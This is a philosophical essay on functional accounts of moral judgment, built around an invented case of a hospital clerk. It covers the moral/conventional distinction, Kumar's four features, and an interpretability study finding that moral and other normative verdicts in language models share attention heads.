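# Functional accounts of moral judgment: suffering, perspective, contradiction and self-interest

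## What a functional account of moral judgment claims

Moral judgment is the mental state of taking something to be morally right, wrong, good or bad. Someone who thinks a neighbour was wrong to keep a lost wallet is making a moral judgment, even if she never mentions it. Philosophers disagree about what sort of state this is: a belief, an emotion, a kind of plan, or some mixture. One answer is a functional account, which identifies the state by its functional role, meaning what typically causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what it typically causes. The definition does not depend on whether the judge is made of neurons or something else.

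One version of this view treats four capacities as the core of moral judgment's functional role: representing suffering, reasoning across perspectives, recognising contradiction and revising beliefs in response, and resisting narrow self-interest. The list combines capacities that different writers argue for, and no single author seems to defend exactly these four.

### Functional role

The idea comes from the philosophy of mind, where it is called functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains it using pain as an admittedly simplistic example. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause anxiety, a belief that the body has been harmed, and a desire for the pain to end. Unless a stronger desire prevents it, pain also makes the sufferer wince or moan. On a functionalist theory, a state is pain if and only if it fills this role.

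Functionalists also define belief by its causes and effects. Perception, or inference from other beliefs, produces a belief, which then combines with desires to produce action. This interaction between mental states separates functionalism from behaviourism, the older view that mental states are just dispositions to behave. Gene may believe that it is about to rain and still leave his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain. A skilled actor can wince on cue without feeling anything. Block makes the same point about desire in *Troubles with Functionalism*. A system could show all the right relations between input and output and still not want the thing in question, because functionalism also requires the right internal states. On a functional account, then, whether a system that prints "that would be wrong" has made a moral judgment depends on what produced the sentence.

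There is an obvious worry about circularity here, since the role of pain mentions belief and desire, and their roles mention each other. The philosopher David Lewis dealt with it in 1972 by defining the whole family at once. He took the theory, replaced each name of a mental state with a variable, and claimed only that something fills the places:

*There are states x, y, z and w such that bodily injury tends to cause x, x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning.*

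The sentence no longer contains any mental words, and pain is whatever takes the place of x. A moral version would need more variables and clauses. A very rough one is that learning that an act hurts someone tends to cause state m, m tends to clash with opposite verdicts on similar cases, and m tends to produce some readiness to act or to blame. The dispute is then over which clauses to include.

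### The same role in different materials

If a role defines the state, then different materials or mechanisms could fill that role. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. For example, a spring, a pot of glue and a cage have little in common physically, but can each work as a mousetrap. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the biological example of memory, for which humans use the hippocampus and bees use very different structures called mushroom bodies.

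Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967, against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Octopuses seem capable of pain, though their nervous systems are not much like ours. It seems at least possible that a silicon android or a Martian full of green slime could feel pain too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument with two premises. Some mental kinds could have several distinct physical realisers, and a kind with several possible realisers cannot be identical with any one of them. So some mental kinds are not identical with any one physical kind.

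That argument is valid, so critics have challenged its premises or the importance of its conclusion. Lewis answered that identity claims are implicitly restricted to a domain. Temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas and something else in a plasma, but nobody concludes that temperature is not physical. Pain could likewise be one state of the nervous system in humans and another in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim extended the reply into a programme of "local" reductions, one for each type of structure. John Bickle has stressed that neuroscientists routinely assume continuity of mechanism across species, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the physical states realising a mental state vary greatly.

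Bickle's point does little to weaken a functional account of moral judgment, because it concerns existing animals with shared ancestors, and the account needs only the possibility of a very different judge. Lewis's reply matters more because it divides functionalists. *Role* functionalists think pain is the property of having some state that fills the role, while *realiser* functionalists think it is the state that fills it, which in humans might be a type of neural firing. Applied to moral judgment, the role view implies that a human and a machine could share the same kind of mental state. On the realiser view, they would share only the looser property of having some state that fills the role.

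None of this shows that moral judgment in particular can be realised by many different mechanisms. That requires an argument closer to ethics, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) give in *Artificial Persons*. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's demand that citizens act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. They read this as a demand for reliability, since people who comply only while it suits them will defect when circumstances change. They suggest that while conscious motives may secure that reliability in humans, other mechanisms could secure it in an AI system, such as training that instils robust dispositions, a written constitution, or software that monitors the system and intercepts forbidden actions. The monitoring software seems the weakest example, because a filter that blocks a bad action looks more like an external constraint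 on the system than part of its judgment. But the general point holds without that example, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not claim that any present system meets Rawls's standard.

### Three things called "functional"

Writers on ethics use the word "functional" for at least three different things, and it is easy to slide between them.

A functional account can describe the role of a mental state or the role of moral words in a shared theory. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's moral functionalism is an account of the second kind. It is the thesis that terms like "right" and "fair" get their meaning from their place in everyday moral theory. Because this thesis is about language, a person could accept it and still deny that any machine makes judgments.

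The remaining use concerns what morality is *for*. Cain (2019), in *What is the Function of Morality?*, separates this purposive sense from the causal one with the example of an insect whose dark colour hides it from predators. The colour's purpose is camouflage because camouflage explains why the colour spread. An exact duplicate of the insect that came into existence by chance would hide just as well, but its colour would have no evolved purpose because it has no history of selection. By the same reasoning, an exact duplicate of a human judge that came into existence by chance would have states with the same causal role but no evolved purpose.

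A functional account of moral judgment doesn't depend on whether morality's purpose is to reduce social conflict and help groups cooperate. Ants cooperate very well without judging anything, so even a complete theory of how morality serves the group would leave open which states are moral judgments. Many philosophers do hold that morality has this purpose. Smyth (2016), in *The function of morality*, cites Jesse Prinz, Richard Joyce, Neil Sinclair and Philip Kitcher, and objects to inferring what morality does now from how it began. A trait may stop serving its original function when the environment changes, as white fur camouflages a polar bear only where the surroundings are white. The usual story places the origin of morality in isolated bands of 50 to 150 people who dealt with one another face to face, and modern Western societies are nothing like that. The objection seems strong.

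### A clerk and an error

One invented case serves as the example throughout. A clerk finds an error that is leaving a patient in pain. If she reports it, the patient gets relief, she loses a bonus, and a colleague feels some embarrassment. If she stays silent, she keeps the bonus. She has always held that other people should report errors. The welfare of the three people, on an arbitrary scale, is as follows.

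| | Clerk | Patient | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reports the error | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| She stays silent | 10 | 10 | 25 |

The figures are stipulations, and they assume that one scale can measure the welfare of three different people, which some philosophers would dispute.

Each of the four capacities deals with a different feature of the case. Representing suffering lets the clerk recognize that the paperwork error is hurting a person. A clerk without that capacity could describe the mistake perfectly and miss why it matters. Reasoning across perspectives lets the clerk see that the same act relieves the patient, embarrasses the colleague and leaves the clerk worse off. The colleague's five points are easy to overlook beside the patient's forty, but they still count.

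The capacity to recognise contradiction applies to her past opinions. She cannot consistently believe that others should report errors and that she may keep quiet about this one unless something relevant sets her situation apart, so she has to find that difference or give up one of the two beliefs. She is also deciding a case in which she could lose her bonus, which gives her a motive to find a difference where none exists. Resisting narrow self-interest means not letting that motive determine her judgment.

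The capacities overlap, of course. She can hardly take up the patient's perspective without representing the pain.

### Judgment, action and moral standing

Suppose the clerk concludes that she ought to report. Cullity (2011), in *Moral judgement*, points out that "moral judgement" can refer to the thinking that led her there, the state she ends up in, what she judges, a general capacity, or the virtue of judging well. The functional account is about the state, which starts at some moment and belongs to her, even though a stranger could judge the same thing.

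She can be in that state and still be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. They preferred the certain option by three to one. Other participants read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and the preference almost exactly reversed. Both groups were making judgments, though at least one was responding badly. A functional account has to count mistaken judgments as judgments, because an account that covered only correct ones would describe moral wisdom instead.

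Acting well is different from judging morally. The clerk might stay silent even though she judges that she ought to report, or she might report only because an auditor is due on Monday, without making any moral judgment. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes functional criteria for AI systems that work in morally sensitive settings and run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It argues that such a system can be deployed without first establishing that it has genuine moral understanding, provided that its behaviour approximates appropriate action across a wide range of contexts. That may well be a sensible rule for deployment, but it doesn't settle whether the system makes moral judgments.

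A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Moral agency presumably requires moral judgment, but judgment may not be enough. If someone locks the clerk in a storeroom, she can still judge that she ought to report the error, but she is not to blame for failing to report it. Responsibility also depends on what she controls and what she could have known.

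A moral *patient* is a being to whom others owe moral concern. If the person in pain is a newborn, he makes no moral judgments, but the clerk still owes him concern. The usual explanation is that the newborn is sentient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the standard definitions. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. It is sentient if, in addition, some of its experiences feel good or bad to it. They also argue that a system with no experience could count as a person in political life if it had a sense of justice and a conception of its own good. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that things can go well or badly for some artificial agents even without consciousness. Both claims are contentious, and whether they are true does not settle whether a system makes moral judgments.

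We can, then, set consciousness aside at the start and look only at roles. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, does this for pleasure and pain, defining a functional version of each as a state that plays the part of pleasure or pain in a system, whether or not the system feels anything. Doing the same for moral judgment is a reasonable way to begin, and Jen Semler argues that the core capacities for moral agency do not need phenomenal consciousness. But a judge who has never felt anything might still be unable to properly represent what a patient in pain is going through.

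### The argument and three readings of its conclusion

Put together, the case for moral judgment in a non-human system runs like this:

1. A state is a moral judgment in virtue of its functional role.
2. The four capacities make up the core of that role.
3. A system unlike a human being could have all four.
4. So such a system would make moral judgments, or come close to it.

Much of the argument depends on what "core" means. If the four capacities make up the whole role, the argument shows that a system with them is capable of moral judgment. If the role also includes something else, such as a susceptibility to guilt, the system has most of what it needs, and how close it comes to moral judgment depends on how much the missing part matters.

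A second gap is that a role belongs to a state, while a capacity belongs to a whole system. The clerk could have all four capacities and use none of them, reaching her verdict out of irritation with her colleague. For the capacities to make up the role of a judgment, they have to affect that judgment, so that the patient's pain helps to produce it and a contradiction can overturn it. A machine with four modules that never exchanged information would satisfy the third premise as worded without making any judgments.

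In *Meta-ethics and AI*, the published work closest to this argument, Lu (2026) proposes crediting an AI system with an ethics of its own when it shows three *functionally integrated* capacities: moral reasoning, moral intentionality and moral reflection. Reasoning includes working out principles for itself, intentionality means intending to do what those principles require, and reflection means revising them when they prove inconsistent. Lu draws a comparison with two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers attributed the win to brute search and rules that people had supplied. When AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, professionals began to study its moves, and it became natural to credit the program with some understanding of the game. Lu thinks a system whose moral responses were as novel and instructive would earn similar credit. He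 holds that current language models fall short because they cannot derive the principles they ought to follow.

The analogy is suggestive, but ethics has no agreed equivalent of Go's winner and score. Lu's claims are also weaker than those in the numbered argument. He offers his threshold as a working tool for inquiry and leaves open whether full moral agency, responsibility or standing would need consciousness. His list does not include suffering or self-interest as separate items, so both need support from elsewhere.

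Any account of this type also faces what Williams calls a specificity problem, which is how finely to describe the role. A description that is too coarse includes things with no mind. Block's example is the economy of Bolivia, which might happen to have states with the right pattern of causes and effects. But if the description includes every quirk of human psychology, it excludes any judge who is not human and makes the third premise false by definition. Williams doubts that one level of detail is correct for all purposes.

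Given these gaps, it helps to distinguish three conclusions of different strength. The strongest is *identity*, the claim that a machine that weighed the clerk's case using all four capacities would be making a moral judgment in the same sense as she does. This claim holds only if the four capacities include everything essential to moral judgment.

*Approximation* is weaker. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a model for it, Eric Schwitzgebel's theory of belief, which holds that believing something involves dispositions to behave, think and have certain experiences. A being with only some of these is a borderline believer, much as a man with thinning hair is borderline bald. A machine with the four capacities but no feelings might likewise be a borderline moral judge, and there would be no further fact about whether it "really" judged.

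The weakest reading is that signs of the four capacities are *mere evidence* of judgment. Williams's review of research on pleasure and pain in language models shows how signs can be evidence without being proof. In one study, Ren and colleagues showed 56 models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them "more happy / less sad". The answers were fairly coherent, and more so in the more capable models. Williams accepts that such research has found internal states that affect what the models do. But the same results could come from a preference, a judgment of value, or playing a character, and the tests do not distinguish these from pleasure. Similarly, a system that writes "she ought to report it" may be judging the case or predicting what a decent person would say.

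People can hold this weakest reading for two different reasons. Some accept that the right role would amount to judgment but think nobody has yet shown that a machine has it. Better experiments could change their minds. Others think judgment requires something beyond any role, such as feeling, so for them a test of the four capacities could provide evidence at most.

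## What makes a judgment a moral one

The clerk can judge that keeping quiet would be wrong because the patient is in pain, prudent because she keeps the bonus, and tactful towards her colleague. Any of these judgments could move her to do something. A functional account of moral judgment has to pick out and explain the judgment that keeping quiet would be *wrong*, or else it is an account of evaluation in general.

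Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgments fundamentally involve desire-like attitudes, which helps to explain why judging that one ought to do something seems so close to being motivated to do it. But people also disapprove of overcooked fish and misplaced commas, so non-cognitivists have to explain what distinguishes moral disapproval from other kinds. Björnsson and McPherson call this the specification problem in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*. Treating moral judgments as beliefs doesn't remove the problem. Kumar (2015) points out in *Moral judgment as a natural kind* that we would still have to say how believing that cheating is morally wrong differs from believing that it is imprudent.

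### The moral/conventional task

In Lawrence Kohlberg's influential theory of moral development, young children think of wrong behaviour as roughly whatever gets punished. His student Elliot Turiel suspected that children make real moral judgments much earlier than the theory allowed, but to show this he needed a way to identify those judgments. Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, describes how Turiel found his criteria in moral philosophy. One was universalisability, the idea that a moral rule applies to everyone in similar circumstances. Another was that moral requirements bind people regardless of what they want or what local institutions permit.

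In the resulting moral/conventional task, a researcher describes a transgression that a child would recognise, such as pushing someone off a swing or chewing gum in class, and then asks questions like these:

- How bad is it?
- Would it also be wrong at another school, or in another country?
- Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it?
- Why is it wrong?

Most children say that pushing someone off a swing would be wrong at any school, even with the principal's permission, because it hurts. They treat chewing gum as wrong only where a rule forbids it, and they justify the rule by custom or the need to coordinate. Kumar's survey of the research finds this pattern in children as young as three, in autistic children and in a wide range of countries, though psychopaths may be an exception. People also tend to rate moral violations as more serious than conventional ones. But Turiel did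 not use seriousness as a criterion, because his participants sometimes thought a conventional offence, such as a boy wearing a dress to school, was worse than a minor moral one, such as a child stealing an eraser.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces philosophers' interest in the distinction to a growing awareness of the work of Turiel and his collaborators, among them Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana. Several philosophers came to treat the ability to draw the distinction as a test of whether someone makes moral judgments at all. This test would suit a functional account because its questions concern what a verdict depends on.

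Stich objects that Turiel seems to have stipulated that these criteria identify *moral* judgments. If "moral judgment" has its ordinary meaning, stipulation can't settle which judgments the term covers. If it is a technical term, finding that three-year-olds make moral judgments in the technical sense doesn't show whether they make them in the ordinary sense.

Stich also suggests a way out for Turiel: treat moral judgment as a natural kind, like gold or water. Chemists started from typical samples of gold, rather than a stipulated definition, and looked for properties that the samples shared and other metals lacked. They could then say that fool's gold wasn't gold. Psychologists could do the same with typical moral judgments. Turiel's criteria would then be a hypothesis that could turn out false, because it implies that the features tend to occur together.

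### Kumar's four features

Kumar defends a revised version of that hypothesis. He thinks people conceive of a moral wrong as serious, general, independent of authority, and objective. If the clerk judges in this way that hiding the error is wrong, she considers it a serious matter that tends to override competing demands. She thinks it would be wrong in other hospitals too, and that her manager's permission would not make it right. If a friend disagrees, she thinks one of them must be mistaken. She would not think any of this about breaking the office dress code, or not to the same degree.

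Kumar drops Turiel's requirement that people justify moral judgments by appeal to harm, justice or rights, because someone who thinks that God's will makes acts wrong still has a view about morality. He adds objectivity, based on a separate set of experiments. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave people statements about ethics, convention and science, told them that somebody disagreed, and asked whether one of the two had to be wrong. The answers about ethics were closer to those about science than to those about convention, though less so for euthanasia and abortion. Kumar attributes the difference to doubt about whether anyone could settle those disputes by reasoning. In a later study, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that people were less likely to say that one side must be wrong when the dissenter came from a remote warrior culture, and less likely still when the dissenter was an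 alien. Kumar concludes that people regard morality as objective among broadly similar groups, and as more objective than convention.

Calling moral judgment a natural kind means that it supports scientific generalisations, for instance about when people cooperate or punish. Kumar adopts the philosopher Richard Boyd's idea that such a kind is a "homeostatic property cluster", a set of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Common descent keeps a biological species' properties together, and emotion during childhood may do the same for moral judgment, as Shaun Nichols has suggested. None of the four features is necessary. A judgment with three of them is an atypical moral judgment, and one with fewer is a borderline case or not a moral judgment.

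The neatest evidence for a cluster is a 1985 experiment by Smetana. She told young children that an action with a nonsense name, such as "piggling", was wrong both at home and at school. The children tended to infer that piggling was also seriously wrong and that no authority could make it acceptable. They knew nothing else about the act, so they can't have been reasoning from its harmfulness.

Kumar claims that his theory has the further advantage of explaining how people with very different moral theories can disagree. If the concept of moral wrongness simply meant "fails to maximise happiness", a utilitarian and a Kantian arguing about solitary confinement would be talking past each other. On Kumar's view, they share a concept with four features and disagree about what falls under it. A machine could presumably join the argument on the same terms if its verdicts had those features.

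### Whether the features hold together

In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stich and colleagues argued that the pattern depends on the examples. Earlier studies had asked almost exclusively about schoolyard harms, even in an experiment that included imprisoned murderers. Kelly and colleagues asked instead about slavery, whipping a drunken sailor and physically abusing military trainees. Many participants thought that whipping the sailor was wrong today but had been acceptable 300 years ago, and that slavery had been acceptable in ancient Greece and Rome. Many also thought abusing trainees was fine unless the authorities prohibited it. These judgments about serious harm lacked the generality or the independence from authority that Turiel's theory predicts.

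Kumar replies that participants may have thought whipping was always wrong other things being equal, but that the need for discipline on an old ship outweighed the wrong. He also argues that moral rules can be more general than conventions without holding everywhere, and that a few deliberately chosen exceptions do not refute a claim about what *usually* goes together. He adds that the findings on authority were much weaker than those on time and place, since in many scenarios participants thought the harm was wrong whatever the authorities said.

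The reply about discipline is plausible for the sailor but harder to apply to slavery, where it isn't obvious what competing duty the participants could have had in mind. Later evidence also counts against the cluster. Stich reports a 2015 study, which he co-authored, of how people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies judged theft, wife-beating, perjury and other adult offences. In all seven, people rated the acts as less bad when they happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four, with non-significant trends in that direction in the other three. These results suggest that generality and independence from authority come in degrees even for central cases. They don't show that people treat perjury as a mere convention, because people can rate an act as less bad and still think it wrong.

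Stich also objects to Kumar's version in particular. He would bet that most people think turning up naked to a grandmother's funeral is worse than stealing an eraser, and he doubts that anyone can give a clear sense to the claim that moral wrongs are "usually" more serious. Another objection, which seems to me more damaging, is that when Stich was writing, nobody had asked the same participants about all four features. The experiments on objectivity did not include questions about authority or generality, so there was no evidence that objectivity belongs to the cluster. Smetana's result supports a link between the other three features, and only in young children.

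Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley doubt that moral judgments have any unifying feature. Against views like Kumar's, they imagine a teacher who tells a child to lie as part of an elaborate lesson about trust. Some people would say that the child may now lie, which makes the wrongness of lying look dependent on authority. Kumar seems right to reply that these people are applying a duty to obey the teacher, and that this duty does not itself depend on anyone's authority. On his account, the teacher's authority only settles what the duty requires on this occasion.

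Sackris and Larsen (2023), in *Are There "Moral" Judgments?*, go further and argue that it is probably impossible to define a distinct moral type of judgment. They offer counterexamples to Kumar's account in both directions. They say that "You shouldn't smoke" is a moral judgment that people don't take very seriously and would give up if the Surgeon General changed the official advice. Galileo's judgment that the earth goes round the sun was serious, general, objective and independent of authority, but it wasn't a moral judgment. And a four-year-old will probably say that you should never touch a hot stove, even in a strange house or if an adult says you can.

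The Surgeon General and Galileo examples are weaker than the hot stove. The Surgeon General is a source of evidence about smoking, and nobody thinks that smoking is bad *because* he says so, so this is not dependence on authority in Kumar's sense. Galileo's judgment was not about what anybody ought to do, whereas Kumar's features are meant to distinguish moral wrongs from other wrongs. Kumar could reply to the hot stove example that the rule is prudential, and that he is concerned with morality as a set of rules for getting along with other people. But that reply excludes the rule because of its subject matter, so the four features alone don't separate moral rules from other rules. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, questions whether the distinction has much significance for philosophers interested in moral judgment.

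### By content or by role

A theory can solve the specification problem either by content, saying what moral judgments are about, or by role, saying how they work in the judge's thinking, whatever they are about. Kumar presents his theory as formal, which puts it close to the second approach, though it also needs some claims about content.

Philosophers argued over the same choice from the 1950s to the 1980s without reaching general agreement, in a debate that Stich reviews. R. M. Hare proposed formal conditions, including universalisability. William Frankena wanted a condition on content as well. He proposed that a set of rules counted as a morality only if it required people to consider how their actions affect others, and to do so from the others' point of view rather than that of their own interests. That rules out pure egoism. It also makes it doubtful whether the Navajo had a morality,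 if John Ladd was right to describe their code as largely egoistic.

Moral judgment is hard to define by content because people moralise almost anything, including diet, dress and sex. In a 1993 study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, participants of low socio-economic status in Brazil and the United States considered harmless but offensive acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. They agreed that nobody was harmed, but still said that the act was wrong, that it would be wrong elsewhere, and that no authority could change this. People also disagree about which judgments to call moral. Stich cites a study in which American Mormons, Muslims, Hindus, Jews and secular people sorted a long list of normative judgments very differently.

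The four capacities combine the two approaches. Representing suffering gives moral judgment a subject matter. Reasoning across perspectives and resisting self-interest come close to Frankena's condition, and together they distinguish the clerk's judgment that silence is wrong from her judgment that it is prudent. Physicists and accountants also recognise contradictions in their work, so that capacity does not help specify what makes a judgment moral.

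This is a reasonable answer to the specification problem, but it fits Haidt's flag case poorly. His participants condemned an act that they thought hurt no one, so on the four-capacity view their verdict is at best a marginal moral judgment, unless people see a victim even there, as the dyadic theory of harm suggests. A defender could accept this and limit the account to the part of morality concerned with how people treat one another. I think that is the better course, though it makes the account less general than its name implies.

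### Shared machinery in 14 language models

The dispute so far concerns people, whose judgments researchers have mostly studied by asking questions. With language models, researchers can also intervene on the internal components. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined 14 open-weight models, whose parameters are available to download. The models were seven pairs from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each consisting of a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, and they ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters. The study mainly targeted attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones.

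The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, invites a verdict on someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A head that pushes the model towards "wrong" could be responding to any of these. To separate them, Liga and colleagues wrote minimal pairs, short phrases in a better and a worse version that differ by a word or so. Five annotators, who did not know the expected results, rated 242 candidates, and the researchers kept 227.

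| Standard | Pairs kept | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
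| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The 107 prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and evidence pairs are the important controls because they require a judgment of conduct that isn't moral. The annotators gave them a mean moral rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.8 for the moral pairs. The researchers tested every pair with prompts ending in "is morally" and with prompts ending in just "is". They scored each prompt by adding up the probabilities the model gave to 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting the probabilities of 14 negative ones. The model's preference for the better version in a pair is that version's score minus the other's.

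They had already picked out ten heads in each model using a separate set of 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones. The method was to run the worse version of a pair, copy in the output that a single head had produced on the better version, and measure how far the score moved. Some pairs produce large effects in nearly every head, so the researchers converted each effect into a share:

*share of head h on pair i = |effect of h on i| ÷ sum of |effect| over all heads on i*

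They then divided the ten heads' average share of the effect on moral pairs by their average share on the other normative pairs. A specialised set of moral heads would give a ratio well above 1. If the ten heads accounted for 20% of the effect on both kinds of pair, the ratio would be 1.

Pooled across the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the researchers had set in advance for differences too small to matter. Even without "morally", the heads still had four to five times the share of ten heads chosen at random.

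Liga and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the ten heads by replacing their output with its average. The preference for the better version fell by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on other normative pairs when the prompt included "morally", and by 18% and 21% when it didn't. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of everyday moral cases, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. When a model had to choose between two options labelled A and B, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing every random set in only about half of the models.

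The heads seem closer to telling good from bad, at least where people are involved, than to specialising in norms. A further test used phrases in which something good or bad simply happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these phrases as on the normative pairs.

The models nevertheless contain information about which standard is at stake. The researchers gave them five worked examples, then asked them to complete a phrase followed by "is a matter of". The models' most probable standard matched the annotators' for 81 to 92% of prompts, compared with 20% by guessing. This information has a small effect on the verdicts. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing or swapping the internal direction associated with moral words reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11%, and had less effect or none on other pairs.

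A separate result shows that labels for a model's internal features can be misleading. The study also used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal state into a long list of features. Some features had seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts, but most of them turned out to respond to the word "morally". They were almost as active when a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally" as they were for a phrase about cruelty, and they were nearly inactive when the cruelty phrase appeared without the word.

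### Whether there is a separate moral faculty

For these models, the study is good evidence against the idea that one set of heads handles moral questions while others handle manners and prudence. The search started from heads that stood out on moral pairs, where specialised heads were most likely to be found. The study does not prove that no specialised part exists. The ten heads account for only about a quarter of the preference, and the researchers say they cannot yet tell what a head computes. They also found some neurons in four Llama models whose removal reduced the moral preference by 5 to 9% and left the other preferences nearly unchanged. But those neurons seemed to respond more to the situation than to the moral standard, because removing them had much the same effect on a phrase about leaving a child's seatbelt unfastened as on one about leaving your own unfastened.

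Shared machinery also doesn't show that a model's moral verdicts and its verdicts on manners are the same kind of state. On a functional account, that depends on their roles, and the experiment measured only a small part of those roles, namely which words a model favours after a short phrase. It didn't test whether the models would judge mocking the child acceptable with a teacher's permission or in another country, so Kumar's four features remain untested. Moral verdicts and verdicts on etiquette could come from the same general machinery and still differ in what would change them and what they lead to. The instruction-tuned models also received plain text without their usual chat format, so the results may not carry over to how they answer in conversation.

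Liga and colleagues explicitly take no side on whether human morality is a domain of its own, as Turiel holds, or one use of a general capacity for evaluation. But the human evidence that Sackris and Larsen collect agrees with the results from models. In brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues, dilemmas about pushing someone off a bridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, while dilemmas about flipping a switch from a distance engaged areas associated with deliberate reasoning. Other reviews of brain imaging have found no region or process used only for moral judgment, and Greene himself now thinks that moral judgment is not a natural kind at the cognitive level.

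A functionalist can accept all of that. Multiple realisability allows for a scattered basis in the brain, and a shared basis is no objection either, since one mechanism can contribute to several roles. Sackris and Larsen admit that different processes can have similar products. A more serious problem would be if the products had no role in common, so that verdicts about a swing and about a whipped sailor behaved differently whenever someone mentioned another century or a permissive captain. Brain scans cannot settle whether they share a role. The experiment Stich found missing would help most, with the same people answering questions about all four of Kumar's features across a wide range of adult wrongs.

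## Representing suffering

The patient's pain makes the clerk's silence a moral question as well as a matter of office procedure. For her judgment to reflect that, four things have to happen:

1. She detects signs of suffering, such as a groan or a note on a chart.
2. She represents a particular person as badly off.
3. She takes this to be bad for that person.
4. She treats it as a reason to relieve the suffering or to avoid causing it.

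A system can complete one of these steps and fail at the next. Hospital software that flags every message containing the word "pain" detects a sign, but it also flags "no pain since Tuesday". A better program might work out that the patient in bed 12 is in severe pain and store this as an 8 in the patient's record. If it handles the 8 in the same way as the bed number, it has recorded the patient's condition without representing that an 8 is worse for the patient than a 2. A program that did represent this would predict that the patient would want the pain to stop and would give up other things to stop it.

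A torturer understands that agony is bad for the victim and that the victim will do a great deal to end it, because his method depends on both. But he fails at the last step, because he treats the agony as a reason to carry on instead of a reason to stop.

Suffering can be a reason against an act without always being decisive. A nurse who gives a painful injection can still count the pain against it, which is why she looks for a gentler way. We can check whether the clerk has completed the last step by imagining that the error had only misspelled the patient's street. If she would judge her silence just as harshly in that case, the pain isn't affecting her verdict. How much the pain should weigh against her bonus is a question about self-interest.

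In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) also separate recognising suffering from caring about it. They say that psychopaths can tell that others have feelings, though less well than most people can, but lack empathy for others' suffering. Whether caring requires feeling something is a separate question.

*Moral Sentimentalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) describes David Hume's account of sympathy, in which we infer a person's feeling from their voice and gestures, and our idea of that feeling becomes so lively that we feel it ourselves. But a clerk who caught the patient's distress in this way could relieve her own discomfort by leaving the ward. She would still need to treat the patient's pain as a reason to help.

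Later steps also influence earlier ones. Schein and Gray describe two turkey farmers. One believes his birds have rich mental lives and hates the idea of harming them. The other keeps his birds in tiny cages on a factory farm and thinks of them only in economic terms. Schein and Gray suggest that the second farmer denies that his birds have minds because believing he was harming them would distress him. They also cite research in which people who had just eaten meat were more likely to deny that similar animals had minds. The clerk could avoid similar distress by deciding that the patient is probably exaggerating.

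### Two models of the response to distress

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that people have a *violence inhibition mechanism*, an idea he took from studies of animals that stop attacking when their opponent shows submission. A sign of distress, such as a sad face or crying, triggers unpleasant arousal and a tendency to withdraw. If a child hits others and repeatedly sees them cry, the thought of hitting starts to trigger the same response. The resulting aversion to hitting doesn't depend on a teacher's rule, which would explain why children say that hitting is wrong even when it's permitted.

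*The Psychopath*, a book review in Metapsychology, describes the mechanism as innate and shared by many mammals. Rhesus monkeys, for example, avoid pulling a chain that brings them food if it also shocks another monkey. The monkeys presumably do not judge the shock to be wrong, so inhibition alone is not enough for moral judgment.

Blair's theory attributes psychopathy to a fault in the mechanism that responds to others' distress, and psychopaths do have trouble with the moral/conventional task. They typically judge wearing pyjamas to a restaurant to be as strictly forbidden as hitting the waiter. But if they lacked the response to distress, we would expect them to treat hitting the waiter as lightly as wearing pyjamas. Blair suggested that his participants judged both strictly because they were in custody and wanted to appear reformed. That may be right, but then the result only weakly supports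 the theory.

*Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* (Blair, 2005) reviewed the mechanism alongside three other explanations of the disorder. Elsewhere, Blair describes a broader problem with decisions that depend on reinforcement, including moral ones.

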